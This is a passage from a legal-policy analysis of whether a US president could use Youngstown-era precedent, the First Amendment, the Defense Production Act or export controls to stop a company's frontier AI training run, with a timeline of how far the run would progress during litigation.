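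A president could also argue that the steel case was different. Truman seized the mills, whereas a stop order would leave the AI company in possession of its data centre, and the steel companies were not making anything dangerous. These differences might win some sympathy, but the president would still lack a statute authorising the order.

### Whether training is speech

The company would probably also claim that the order violated the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals court held, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, that source code could be protected expression and that export rules on publishing encryption software were an unlawful restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is influential but not binding.

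Bernstein wanted to publish his code so that other people could read it, but the hypothetical company wants to keep its model secret, and the model's weights are numbers that no person can read. For this reason, Bullock and colleagues think the case for restricting weights may be stronger than for restricting other code.

The company would do better to argue that choosing how a model should respond is an editorial decision, like choosing what a newspaper prints. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court accepted that the First Amendment protects some decisions about what users see on social media, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends to automated systems. But an order that applied to any run above a certain size would not depend on the content of the model's responses. If officials had singled out the company after it criticised them, it could make the retaliation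 claim that succeeded for Anthropic in California.

### Whether existing law is enough

In September 2026 Trump said the government could already deal with threats from AI by using the Defense Production Act and other national security laws. Phillips (2026) reported his claim in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, along with experts' warnings that nobody had tested these laws against frontier models.

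Trump's view has some merit. Congress wrote Title I very broadly, and judges are reluctant to overrule a president who says the country is in immediate danger. An order can also have an effect before any judge considers it. Baker has argued that the mere possibility that a power will be used can get a company to cooperate. The record on that is mixed, since Anthropic refused to give in to a threatened DPA order in February but obeyed an actual export order in June.

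Ball and Frazier (2026) took nearly the opposite view in May in *Kicking the Tires*, which considered whether the president could make companies submit new models to the government for testing before release. They dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act in a sentence or two because courts would be unlikely to accept the strained readings this would require. They examined the DPA at more length but found no clear basis in it for compulsory testing of a model with little connection to a specific defence effort, and they regarded its information power as a minor tool for administering the rest of the Act. They proposed voluntary testing instead.

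Their article did not consider export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic a month later. That action weakens any general claim that the president cannot act against a model, but it does not affect their reading of the DPA, which matters more for a model still in training.

Bullock and colleagues take a position between these. Their short answer was that existing law could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing chips, training and release, but they thought parts of one were possible and rated further use of the DPA as reasonably likely. They also considered the main public objections to Biden's order legally dubious, so they had more confidence in the information power than Ball and Frazier did.

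The three are partly answering different questions. Trump was talking about an emergency, Ball and Frazier about routine testing, and Bullock and colleagues about a permanent system. Ordering a company to stop one run for a few weeks is a smaller step than creating a licensing system, which helps Trump's case, but it is more drastic than asking the company for information. The allocation power gives the president a defensible legal argument, but the argument has no precedent, and a company with good lawyers would have a reasonable chance of defeating it.

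### The remaining 45 days

Officials would first have to know about the run. Since the repeal of Biden's order, no general federal rule has required the company to report it. They might hear from an employee, an outside evaluator or a chip supplier, or notice a site drawing about 225 megawatts, but they couldn't reliably learn from any of these how far the run had got. In this case they already knew enough to ask the company to stop, and they could get the rest by subpoena if the company answered promptly.

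The president could issue an order within a day if his or her lawyers had already prepared it. A letter from the Commerce Department could take effect as soon as the company received it. A priority contract may take longer, because the regulations ordinarily give a company ten working days to accept or reject a DX order.

Rozenshtein expects that a company faced with a formal DPA order would comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. Wilfully disobeying a Title I order carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is negligible, but the executives would care about the prison sentence. The government could also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that disobeyed the court would risk punishment for contempt. The DPA shields a company that obeys from damages for doing so, even if a court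 later finds the order invalid.

The rows below show how far the run would get if the company kept training while the dispute continued.

| Days after the refusal | What could happen by then | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company refuses to stop | 50% |
| 1 | The president signs an order, or the Commerce Department sends a letter | 51% |
| 7 | A judge rules on a temporary restraining order | 58% |
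| 14 | The time to accept or reject a DX order runs out | 66% |
| 17 | As long as Anthropic waited for its first injunction against the Pentagon | 69% |
| 45 | The run ends | 100% |
| 55 | As long as the Supreme Court took to rule after Truman seized the steel mills | Finished ten days earlier |

The 55 days in the last row could also help the government. Truman's order was unlawful, but appeals kept the mills in government hands for nearly all of that time. If judges left a stop order in force while they considered it, the company would lose almost two months even if it eventually won. It could then restart from its saved version and finish in another 45 days.

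Meanwhile the company could use the half-trained model. If the order named only the current run, the company could start reinforcement learning on the saved version or use the model in its own research. It might also try to send the saved version to a data centre abroad and finish training there. That would be an export in the ordinary sense. The Commerce Department could require a licence for it by letter, and its authority to do so would be much less doubtful than in any of the other cases.
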